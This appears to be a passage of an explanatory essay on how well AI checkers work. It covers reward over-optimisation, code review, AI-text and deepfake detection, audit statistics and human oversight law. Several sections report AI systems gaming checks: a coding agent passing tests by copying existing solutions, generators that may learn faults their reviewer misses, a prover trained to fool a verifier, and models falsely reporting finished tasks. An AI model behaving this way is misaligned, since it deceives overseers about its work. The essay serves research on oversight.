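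Collecting more human judgments helps, but surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the improvement a generator can achieve is roughly proportional to:

√min(log *M*, *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons used to train the checker, and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, which is *d*² in the earlier notation. The smaller of log *M* and *K* limits the possible improvement. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log *M*, so the greatest possible improvement rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The developer should let *K* grow at the same rate as log *M*, because a larger *K* risks over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes some of the data.

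Aouad and colleagues proved limits of this form for a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is independent of the quality of the others. They then tested the formula on real language models with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But they also used a large reward model instead of people to judge quality, so neither study shows exactly where the curve would turn if people were the judges.

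### Passing more tests with worse work

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, gives an example without a stand-in for people. It describes training a coding agent to repair faults in software. The checker was a set of automated tests, and the agent earned a reward when its repaired code passed them.

Tests check the finished code, not how the agent produced it. On the training tasks, 60% of all attempts passed, but 72% passed when the agent had found an existing solution instead of working one out. Agents did this in only 4% of attempts, but training reinforces whatever passes, so the habit could spread. The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that reads the full record of the agent's actions and reduces the reward for suspicious shortcuts. The table shows average results on three public benchmarks, with the totals calculated by addition.

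| Share of tasks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The agent trained without the monitor looked better on pass rate alone, but the monitor flagged about two in five of its passes. Late in that agent's training, the number of passes without shortcuts fell sharply, while the overall pass rate could still rise. This is over-optimisation again, with tests in place of a reward model.

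The comparison has a weakness, because the monitor used in training also determined which passes counted as clean. An agent that had learned shortcuts the monitor missed would look honest in the table. The Qwen team tried to prevent this by having an AI reviewer search recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut after each stage of training and add recurring ones to the monitor's list. A separate group would still need to inspect a sample of the supposedly clean passes to estimate how many shortcuts remained.

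Sometimes a different kind of checker removes the problem. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, checkers that judged code and screenshots encouraged the models to write longer and longer code. A checker that operated the page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, produced better results on test tasks, and code length stayed stable. Extra code doesn't help much when the checker tests whether the page works.

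*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed checker can stay effective as generators improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their checkers. Its experiments show only that particular checkers failed during training. Gao and colleagues also found that their larger generator did not exploit its checker any more than the smaller one did. But their generators could only write answers, whereas a coding agent can search for information and run commands, and a more capable agent can probably find more unintended ways to pass. The conclusion of *The Verification Horizon* is therefore plausible for agents, but not proved.

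### When one model writes and checks

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues expect both abilities to improve together as the model gets more capable, but that doesn't guarantee that fewer faults will get through.

Suppose a model writes ten serious faults in every 100 changes and catches 70% of them when it reviews its own code, so three get through. Its successor writes five, but these are the faults that are hardest for such models to detect, and it catches 40% of them, so three still get through. Users are no safer, even though the new model writes better code and may also be better at reviewing other people's code.

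AI-written code may be harder for OpenAI's reviewer to check than human-written code. When OpenAI gave the reviewer less computing power, the share of faults the reviewer caught fell faster on AI-written code. But the two sets of faults may simply have differed in difficulty.

The generator could also learn to write code whose faults its own reviewer tends to miss, even if nobody intends this. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in AI-written and human-written code. They report that the reviewer has remained similarly effective on both.

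This is only partly reassuring, because if the reviewer started finding fewer problems in AI-written code, the code might have improved or its faults might have become harder to see. If the number of problems found stayed level, both could be happening. Later repairs provide a little more evidence. OpenAI reports that merged changes now need them less often, but it gives no figures.

OpenAI also keeps the checker it uses in training separate from the reviewer it gives to developers. The two need different thresholds and work from different information. The training checker has extra details of the task, whereas the reviewer often has to infer what a developer wanted. Keeping them separate also helps avoid over-optimisation, because a generator trained against the developers' reviewer might learn to pass its reviews with overly cautious or stylised code, which would make the reviewer less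 useful on real work.

This separation, like keeping the final exam out of the practice papers, should help, but the generator and the reviewer still share an underlying model. In the talk about the system, Trębacz called this a risk in itself, because the generator might avoid the reviewer's objections by default.

### Training a model to be easier to check

Training against a checker can also make work easier to check. Researchers at OpenAI showed this with a prover-verifier game, in which a prover model writes solutions and a smaller verifier model judges whether they are correct.

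In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

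The researchers then trained the prover in two roles. In its helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions, including ones from earlier rounds, and learned to tell them apart.
2. The prover trained against the new verifier in both roles.

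The training aims to produce a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution, however convincing (soundness). Neither can be perfect in practice, but over successive rounds the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge, even though no people took part in the training. By the end, people could judge its solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, which were much less accurate.

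The prover gained this clarity but lost some accuracy. It got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee propose using one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check, without changing the answer. In their own smaller experiment, the solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while an ordinary prover-verifier game scored 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

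The size of the verifier also matters. In Kirchner and colleagues' main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. When the two were equally large, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, and people found the solutions hard to read. The training settings may have been wrong for that size, but the researchers also suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier very like itself. If so, OpenAI's arrangement for code, where one model does both jobs, may be a poor way to get this benefit.

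All of this work used school maths problems with known answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly used such games for training, whereas a person reviewing a finished answer faces a fixed model and may make mistakes. Code could be a good next test, because developers can plant faults and therefore know the right verdict. The method would be harder to use for content moderation, where experts often disagree about the answer.

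### Who wins if the generator keeps improving?

There is a mathematical limit on how well any checker can tell AI-written text from human writing, and it depends on how different the two kinds of text are.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest possible gap between the probability that an AI text has some property and the probability that a human text has it. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

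The proof starts from the fact that no threshold can catch a share of AI texts that exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than TV. Adding up the best possible results over all false-alarm rates gives the formula. If TV is 0.2:

0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2²/2 = 0.68

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text were 0.2, even the best possible detector would rank an AI text above a human one only 68% of the time. This limit is a bigger problem when a detector is used to accuse someone. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts could catch at most 21% of AI texts. To catch 90% of them at that false-alarm rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

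The theorem doesn't give a value of TV for today's models. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people, and they found signs of this when they compared larger and smaller versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. But developers now train chatbots to produce responses that earn approval, as well as to imitate human writing. This can push chatbots towards a recognisable style, so a more capable one isn't necessarily harder to detect.

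Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but point out that a checker often has more than one text from the same source, such as a social media account with hundreds of posts. Small differences add up across these texts, so as long as TV is above zero, enough independent samples bring the best possible AUROC as close to 1 as needed.

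Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of an AI's posts and 40% of a person's, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) for a single post is then 0.2, and the best guess about one post is right 60% of the time. With 101 independent posts, a checker that tests whether the phrase appears in more than half of them is right about 98% of the time. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the checker would need about 400 posts to be as accurate. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that, in general, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so each time a generator halves the difference, the checker needs about four times as much text.

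In the experiments, giving a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Longer texts also helped, though the models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old.

The two results are consistent. A platform that suspects an account of being a bot may be able to collect enough posts to tell, provided the same source wrote them all. A teacher with one short essay or a shopper reading a single review doesn't have enough text. If generators do get closer to human writing, single short texts will be the first to become impossible to classify.

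Both theorems concern the best possible detector, and real ones can fail much earlier because they have learned patterns specific to particular models. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested its detectors on text from three models not seen in training, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the share of AI text they missed varied widely between models. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) found that two older detectors became noticeably less accurate on text from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, although a new method designed to ignore features specific to individual generators held up better.

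Detectors don't always get worse when the generator changes. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) found that detectors trained on essays from one GPT model often worked on essays from others. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), one detector kept an AUROC of at least 0.976 on five unfamiliar models, as long as the texts came from the collection of questions it had trained on. Another detector fell to between 0.50 and 0.61 on a different collection, whichever model had written the text. The five models were small and fairly old, but the results suggest that a detector's failures on new material aren't always caused by a change of generator.

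### Deepfake detectors and marks of origin

Deepfake detectors have the same weakness. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested leading open-source detectors on images, audio and video that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with earlier benchmarks, AUROC fell by 45% for images, 48% for audio and 50% for video. A drop of that size leaves a nearly perfect detector doing about as well as guessing. Commercial detectors, and detectors retrained on some of this material, did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

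This fits the earlier comparisons with people, in which algorithms did well only on a familiar type of fake. Retraining can restore accuracy, but someone must first collect the new fakes and label them correctly, which ordinary people can't do reliably.

Provenance marking avoids some of this race by recording where an item came from, so nobody has to infer it from flaws. One of the two main approaches is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the generator adds to its output. A text model, for example, can slightly favour words from a secret list, and anyone with the list can count them. Sadasivan and colleagues note that watermarked text can be statistically very different from human writing. TV is then close to 1, and their limit allows almost perfect detection, however natural the text seems to a reader.

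The other approach attaches a signed record to a file, stating which camera or program made it and listing later edits. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed C2PA, a standard that works this way. A better image generator doesn't make the signature easier to forge, because the signature's security depends on a secret key, not on how the picture looks.

Both approaches need cooperation. The developer of a generator has to add the mark, and people can run freely downloadable models that don't add one. Many apps also discard the signed record when they copy or compress a file. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence of whether a video is genuine, and a platform that treated every unmarked video as fake would reject most genuine ones.

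Marks are more useful where the checker can require them. An insurer could require customers to photograph a damaged car in its own app, which signs the photographs immediately. A social network can't demand that of everyone who posts a video. Even with a reliable mark, its moderators would learn only that a video came from an AI. They would still have to decide whether it broke the rules, which Meta and the Oversight Board disagreed about in the case of the Scottish councillor.

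## How can anyone tell whether the checker works?

Testing an AI checker means comparing its decisions with the right answers, which somebody has to supply. If a company replaced its human reviewers because they made too many mistakes, their decisions are a doubtful standard for judging the AI.

Suppose experts label a set of posts as harmful or harmless and get 90% of them right. An AI that is always right would agree with the experts 90% of the time. An AI that had learned to copy the experts, mistakes included, would agree with them 100% of the time and look like the better checker, although it would be right only 90% of the time.

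The checker is easier to test where people fell behind only because they lacked time, since they can judge a sample without hurrying. Extra time doesn't help much with deepfakes, so researchers test deepfake detection using fakes they made themselves or collected from a known source, rather than relying on people to identify them.

### Where the right answers come from

Expert labels are less reliable when the experts disagree with one another. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three experienced developers labelled 60 comments by an AI code reviewer. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. When experts disagree this much, a small difference between two checkers' scores may only reflect which experts did the labelling.

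Agreement doesn't prove that labels are right either. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has specialists label a "golden set" of posts, which it uses to score its human moderators and its LLMs. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, point out that moderators can agree closely with each other and still disagree with the golden set, which suggests they have all misunderstood a rule in the same way. The golden set also rests on human judgment, but that is less of a problem in moderation than elsewhere, because the platform writes the rules and its policy experts decide what they mean.

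A checker can be tested on planted faults without anyone having to judge whether a fault is there, because whoever planted it knows. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used this method. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared real and planted faults in code that describes computer chips. Each of 42 designs had one version with a real mistake by a code-writing AI and another with a single planted change, such as a swapped operator. Twelve AI models reviewed every version. They missed the real fault in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) but the planted one in only 9 of 504 (1.8%), so a test with planted faults alone would have put the miss rate at about a third of the rate for real faults.

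Checkers can also do better on real faults than on planted ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how often AI agents identified the cause of a fault in a data system. Three models succeeded on 43%, 19% and 11% of planted faults, and on 70%, 45% and 10% of real incidents. The success rates on planted faults were a poor guide to those on real incidents, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. That is some support for using planted faults to choose between checkers, although the test covered only three models and ten real incidents.

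There is some evidence that planted faults can look realistic. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no sign that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones, though it took the "natural" bugs from a collection that it elsewhere calls synthetic. A planted bug can also look natural and still be easier to find than a real one.

Planted faults can also make false alarms look more common than they are. If a reviewer finds a real bug that was already in the code, the test counts it as a false alarm, a flaw that *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) acknowledges in its own method. A supposed fault may also not be real. Mahmud found that six apparently faulty designs had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator, and those six accounted for half of all the misses.

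People can compare the checker's decisions with later events, such as chargebacks, reverts and production incidents, instead of relying on a reviewer's opinion. But this evidence arrives late or, in many cases, never. A bank doesn't learn what would have happened to a payment it declined, and a bug that nobody has triggered leaves no record.

It can also be hard to connect an outcome to the decision that allowed it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, looked for the code changes that had introduced bugs by finding the last edit to the lines that each repair replaced. An AI model then rejected 432 of the 1,168 matches, because the last edit often hadn't caused the bug.

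The best choice depends on the field.

| What the AI checks | Best main source | What it leaves out | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Chargebacks | Declined payments | Approving a small random share of them |
| Posts and videos | Expert labels on a random sample | Cases where experts disagree | Successful appeals |
| Code changes | Bugs found after merging | Bugs nobody has noticed | Planted faults |
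| Coding agents' commands | Planted commands | Dangers nobody thought to plant | Expert review of real sessions |

### How many passed items must an auditor read?

False alarms are fairly easy to count, because people can look through what the checker flagged. Misses are harder to count, because they are scattered among everything it let through. In the example of a platform that receives a million items a day, the checker passes 985,550 of them, and 500 of those are harmful. An auditor reading passed items at random would read about 1,970 for every miss found. At two minutes an item, that would take about 66 hours.

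One miss doesn't establish a rate. The margin of error depends almost entirely on how many misses the auditor finds:

relative margin of error ≈ 1.96 ÷ √(misses found)

The 1.96 gives a margin that should hold 95% of the time. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, the auditor has to find about 96 of them, which means reading about 189,000 items. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, gives a figure close to 96, roughly 100. Reading 189,000 items would take 6,300 hours, as much time as the platform's reviewers spend on flagged items in 13 days.

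Less reading may be enough if the platform mainly wants to know the checker's recall. Finding 96 misses would show that the checker misses between 400 and 600 items a day. Since it catches 4,500, its recall is between 88% and 92%. Reading only a quarter as many items, about 47,000, doubles the width of the range to between 300 and 700 misses a day, but recall is still between about 87% and 94%.

Small audits often find nothing, which is easy to mistake for good news. If a share *p* of passed items is harmful, the chance that *n* random items are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which that chance is still 5% is approximately:

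3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if an auditor reads 300 passed items and finds no misses, as many as 1% of passed items could still be harmful. That would be about 9,900 a day, more than the number of harmful items the platform receives, so the audit sets no useful limit on misses. A clean audit of 3,000 items lowers the limit to about 990 misses a day, still twice the true number. An audit of that size would find none of the imaginary checker's misses about 22% of the time.

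### Looking where the misses are likely to be

Auditors can read far fewer items by sampling risky ones at a higher rate. Suppose 400 of the 500 misses are in the 5% of passed items with the highest risk scores. The best plan is then to read about 24,000 items from that 5% and 52,000 from the rest. This gives the same 20% margin with 76,000 items instead of 189,000.

The auditor must correct for the uneven sampling, or the platform will look far worse than it is. Each miss found in the risky group represents about 2 misses in the whole collection, while each miss found in the rest represents about 18.

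Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views goes to rule-breaking posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold compared with sampling by views alone. In the paper's simulation, using the scores narrowed the margin of error by 46%, a reduction that would otherwise take more than three times as many labels.

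Auditors can tilt the sample too far toward high-scoring posts. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated sampling depend much more strongly on the score, the margin of error became 2.9 times as wide as with the moderate version. The few violations found among low-scoring posts each represented so many others that finding one more or one fewer greatly changed the estimate. In the example above, the auditor would find only five or six misses in the low-risk group. Liu warns that the usual formulas can understate the uncertainty here and recommends always taking part of the sample without regard to risk.

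If the auditor uses the checker's own score to choose which items to review, the audit will rarely include harmful items that the checker was confident were safe. An auditor who uses a score from a differently built model is more likely to find them.

### When the auditor makes mistakes too

These calculations assume that the auditor is always right. If the auditor instead recognises 90% of the misses but wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless items harmful, its count for everything the checker passed would include 450 real misses and about 985 harmless items wrongly counted as misses. The checker's recall would then appear to be 76% instead of 90%.

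If the auditor's own error rates are known, a formula by the statisticians Rogan and Gladen recovers the true share:

(measured share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the correction reduces 1,435 apparent misses to 500. But when harmful items are this rare, the result is very sensitive to the auditor's false-alarm rate. If the platform believed that rate was 0.1% and it was really 0.12%, the corrected figure would be about 720.

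A safer remedy is to have specialists recheck everything the auditor calls harmful, which would be only about 275 items in a sample of 189,000. This would remove most of the misses the auditor reported by mistake, but it couldn't recover the real ones the auditor overlooked.

The auditor may itself be an AI. At Pinterest, an LLM labels the sampled posts, which Dobi and colleagues say costs less than a tenth as much as human review. The LLM is separate from the models that enforce the rules, and people check a random sample of its labels. Without those checks, Pinterest couldn't tell whether its content had changed or the LLM was making different mistakes.

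The error rates also need to be measured again whenever the work changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an AI judge's error rates on one agent's work can't in general be applied to another's. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against known answers, because a judge overrates models that share its mistakes.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

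It is possible to estimate how accurate several checkers are without knowing any of the right answers. If two checkers are right with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, and their errors are independent, the share of items they agree on is:

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

Two checkers giving yes-or-no verdicts agree when both are right or both are wrong. With three checkers, the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations, which can be solved for each checker's accuracy. Suppose every pair agrees on 82% of items, the checkers make mistakes independently, and each does better than guessing. Each must then be right 90% of the time, since any two would both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%.

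The statisticians Dawid and Skene were perhaps the first to address this problem, in 1979, according to *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014). Their method can start with the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer. It estimates each checker's error rates against those answers, works out new answers that give more weight to the better checkers, and repeats until the results stop changing. The final result may still be poor, because the procedure guarantees only that no small adjustment would fit the data better.

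Hui and Walter (1980) found a way to estimate error rates with only two tests. Doctors and vets use the method when no perfect test for a disease exists. It requires two groups with different base rates. In each group, the auditor measures the share of cases in which both tests are positive, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. These four shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, which are the recall and false-alarm rate of each test and the base rate in each group.

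A platform could try this with two moderation models and posts from new and old accounts. But the method assumes that each test works equally well in both groups, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains. That could easily be false if people with new accounts disguise their spam better.

Hui and Walter's method also assumes that the tests make independent errors, which is the bigger problem for AI checkers. Suppose three checkers are each right 80% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.44, slightly above the 0.39 that Kohli measured among AI judges on one task. Any two of them are then both wrong on about 11% of items, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Any two also agree on 82% of items, the same rate as for independent checkers with 90% accuracy. The method would therefore estimate each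 checker's error rate at 10%, half the true rate.

Medical researchers have found the same thing. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that when simulated tests shared mistakes, assuming their errors were independent gave biased estimates. That assumption was still much better than treating one imperfect test as always right. So estimates based on agreement between checkers may be useful when the alternative is to trust a single checker completely, as long as nobody mistakes them for measured accuracy.

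A small set of examples with reliable answers helps a great deal. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored errors the judges shared. They recommend measuring those errors on trusted examples before relying on the judges' vote.

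### How good are AI code reviewers?

Several recent benchmarks, or standard tests, try to measure how many problems AI code reviewers find. The results depend heavily on where each test's list of problems came from.

The simplest approach is to see whether the AI raises the same issues as the people who originally reviewed the code. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that eight models detected between 15% and 31% of the issues people had raised in 350 pull requests. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned 234 human comments into automated tests. A coding agent then revised the code using reviews from each of four AI tools, and the revised code passed between 20% and 32% of the tests, depending on the tool.

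Human reviewers score 100% on a test that uses their own comments as the answer key. Their score doesn't show how many problems they missed, and an AI gets no credit for finding those problems. When Zhang, Ruan and colleagues read 92 of the AI tools' comments, they judged 84% useful. The tools' low scores therefore seem to come mostly from raising different issues than the human reviewers did, although a useful suggestion may matter less than finding a bug.

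Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *AACR-Bench* how incomplete the original lists can be. They started with 391 issues from human reviews of 200 pull requests, then asked six LLMs to look for more. Software engineers confirmed another 1,114, so the original reviewers had raised only about a quarter of the problems now known. The longer list is fairer to AI reviewers because it credits them for finding real problems that the original reviewers missed. But it still overstates how much they catch, because it leaves out any problem that both the original reviewers and all six LLMs missed.

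Bugs found after merging are a better test, since someone had to fix them whether or not a reviewer had noticed them. Pereira and colleagues tested AI systems on 174 such bugs, and the best systems found about a third. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it only by its comments would not have known how many bugs it missed.

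Yang and colleagues got much higher scores with newer models that could explore the whole project. They tested them on 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs, and the rest were found only after the code was merged. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found later, counting only the first five comments in each review.

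The 64.2% is the most useful number in any of these studies for deciding whether to add an AI reviewer, because it measures what the AI finds that people missed. The 79.6% matters more for deciding whether to replace people with AI, because it means the AI missed about one in five of the bugs that people had caught. Neither figure covers bugs that nobody has found yet, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of the AI's comments were wrong.

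An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs overall, while one using Opus 5, from July, found 71.9%. Scores like these soon go out of date, so a company choosing a reviewer would do better to build a similar test from its own past bugs, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

False alarms can be a bigger problem than missed faults, at least on hardware code. Eleven of the twelve models Mahmud tested missed no more than 3.5% of faulty designs in the main test, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of correct ones. A model that rejects nearly everything will also catch most faults, even if it can't identify them. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%, so a test should score the explanation as well as the verdict.

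### Research that nobody can check

In code, a bug eventually causes trouble and somebody finds it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan where waiting for trouble could be catastrophic. AI agents would take over alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The agents would gather evidence on whether the next, more capable model is safe to release, and that model would then help to assess its successor.

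The argument holds even if the agents aren't sabotaging the work. Much of this research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how well the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much more powerful one. If people train agents on these flawed judgments, the agents will learn to produce research that looks right to people, and the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones people don't notice.

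Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that hides the flaw, they will all miss it at least 10% of the time. Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when the researchers are copies of one model.

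In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. A wrong assessment of an AI's safety would be exposed only by releasing the AI, which could cause harm before anyone corrected the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to test the agents on fuzzy tasks where somebody does know the answer. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work in a field they don't understand, while experts in that field supply the right answers. Agents could also attempt research problems whose solutions appeared after the agents' training data ends. Or one team could plant errors in a collection of papers for another team to find.

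These tests would be valuable, particularly if they showed that a review method regularly fails. Passing them would be weaker evidence that the method works, because experts can supply answers only to questions people can already settle, and testers can hide only errors that somebody has thought of. Researchers would still have to judge whether success on these questions carries over to the ones nobody can answer, and that judgment is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

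So far, the claim that AI research will be harder to check than human research also rests on argument rather than direct measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite current models that cheat on impossible coding tasks or falsely report finishing them, but accept that many such errors are easy to catch today. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving reviewers human and AI studies with known flaws of similar seriousness and comparing how many flaws they find in each.

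### What an outside auditor needs

For now, most evidence about AI checkers comes from the companies that run them. Outsiders can't verify Meta's claim that its LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes than people. Pinterest describes its method in detail but doesn't publish what share of views go to rule-breaking content. The EU's public database of moderation decisions lists only the content that platforms acted against, so it can't show what their checkers missed.

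To measure misses and false alarms, an outside auditor would need:

- a random sample of items the checker passed as well as items it blocked, which the auditor draws and the company can't filter
- the probability that each item had of entering the sample, if the auditor samples by risk
- the context needed to judge each item, such as the account's history, the surrounding code or a later chargeback
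- a record of which model, instructions and threshold produced each decision
- permission to submit planted items without the company knowing which they are.

An auditor who can only send test items to the checker could check its answers to those items, but couldn't estimate how much harmful material gets through in practice. Public examples can also be misleadingly easy. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on 800 bugs from one large company's private code, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

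This much access is risky because the samples could include private messages, payment records and trade secrets. The auditor could work inside the company's systems and publish only totals and error rates, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. Some tests, such as letting through a random share of the payments the checker would have declined, would also cost the company money or expose users to harm.

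Audits need repeating, too. One that takes a year may describe a checker that the company has already replaced.

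## What is left for people to do, and do they do it well?

People still have important work to do even when an AI checker makes almost all the individual decisions. They have to write the rules it applies, set its thresholds, decide escalated cases and appeals, audit samples of its decisions, stop it when it goes wrong, and take responsibility for the results. Meta has kept several of these jobs for people, and RADAR sends risky code changes to human reviewers.

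Nobody can do these jobs well without enough information, time and authority.

| Job | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Cases the current rules get wrong, and what the law allows | Weeks, before launch and after each change | To change a rule or refuse to launch |
| Setting thresholds | Misses and false alarms at each setting, and the harm each does | Hours, whenever the items change | To choose a safer setting that costs money |
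| Deciding escalated cases and appeals | The full case, the reason for the flag, and the affected person's account | Minutes to days per case | To overturn the checker |
| Auditing samples | Random items that the checker passed, as well as ones it blocked | Days or weeks per audit | To draw the sample and report bad results |
| Stopping the system | Current error rates, and what will replace the system | Seconds for a coding agent, days for a benefits system | To stop it without permission from those who profit from it |
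| Answering for the result | A record of who decided what | Enough to investigate | Control over design, staffing and thresholds |

### Writing the rules and setting the thresholds

A bad rule does more damage after a handover. An official who applies it by hand may notice an absurd result and look into it, as Australian officials often did before Robodebt. Government lawyers had told the people running Robodebt about the legal problem before any letters went out, but nobody with the authority to stop the scheme acted on the warning.

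LLM moderators make writing the rules easier and riskier. Editing the policy can change decisions on millions of posts at once, so rule writers should test new wording on past cases first.

There is much less evidence on how well people set thresholds, but they clearly have a reason to set them badly if somebody else pays for the mistakes. Suppose *M* is the cost of a missed fraud and *F* is the cost of declining a legitimate payment. Declining a payment is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above:

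*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a missed fraud costs £100 and a false alarm costs £20, the bank should decline payments that are more than 17% likely to be fraudulent. But if the shopper and the shop bear £15 of that £20, a false alarm costs the bank only £5, and it minimises its own costs by declining payments that are more than about 5% likely to be fraudulent. It would then decline many payments that it ought to approve, even if it knew its error rates perfectly.

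### Where EU law requires a person

Three EU provisions require human involvement in some automated decisions, but as of December 2026 they cover little of the checking in content moderation, payments and code.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with exceptions. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Other laws that include safeguards can also authorise such decisions.

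An online platform may remove a post automatically, but if the user complains, Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't make it solely by automated means. The same rule applies when someone reports a post and complains that the platform left it up. In the case of the Scottish councillor, nobody at Meta looked at either appeal, which would probably have broken this rule if the case had arisen in the EU.

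Under this wording, supervising a decision might not require reading the complaint. It's unclear whether a platform complies if an LLM drafts 1,000 answers an hour while one employee watches a dashboard.

Article 14 of the AI Act is more detailed but covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

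The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies need weren't ready.

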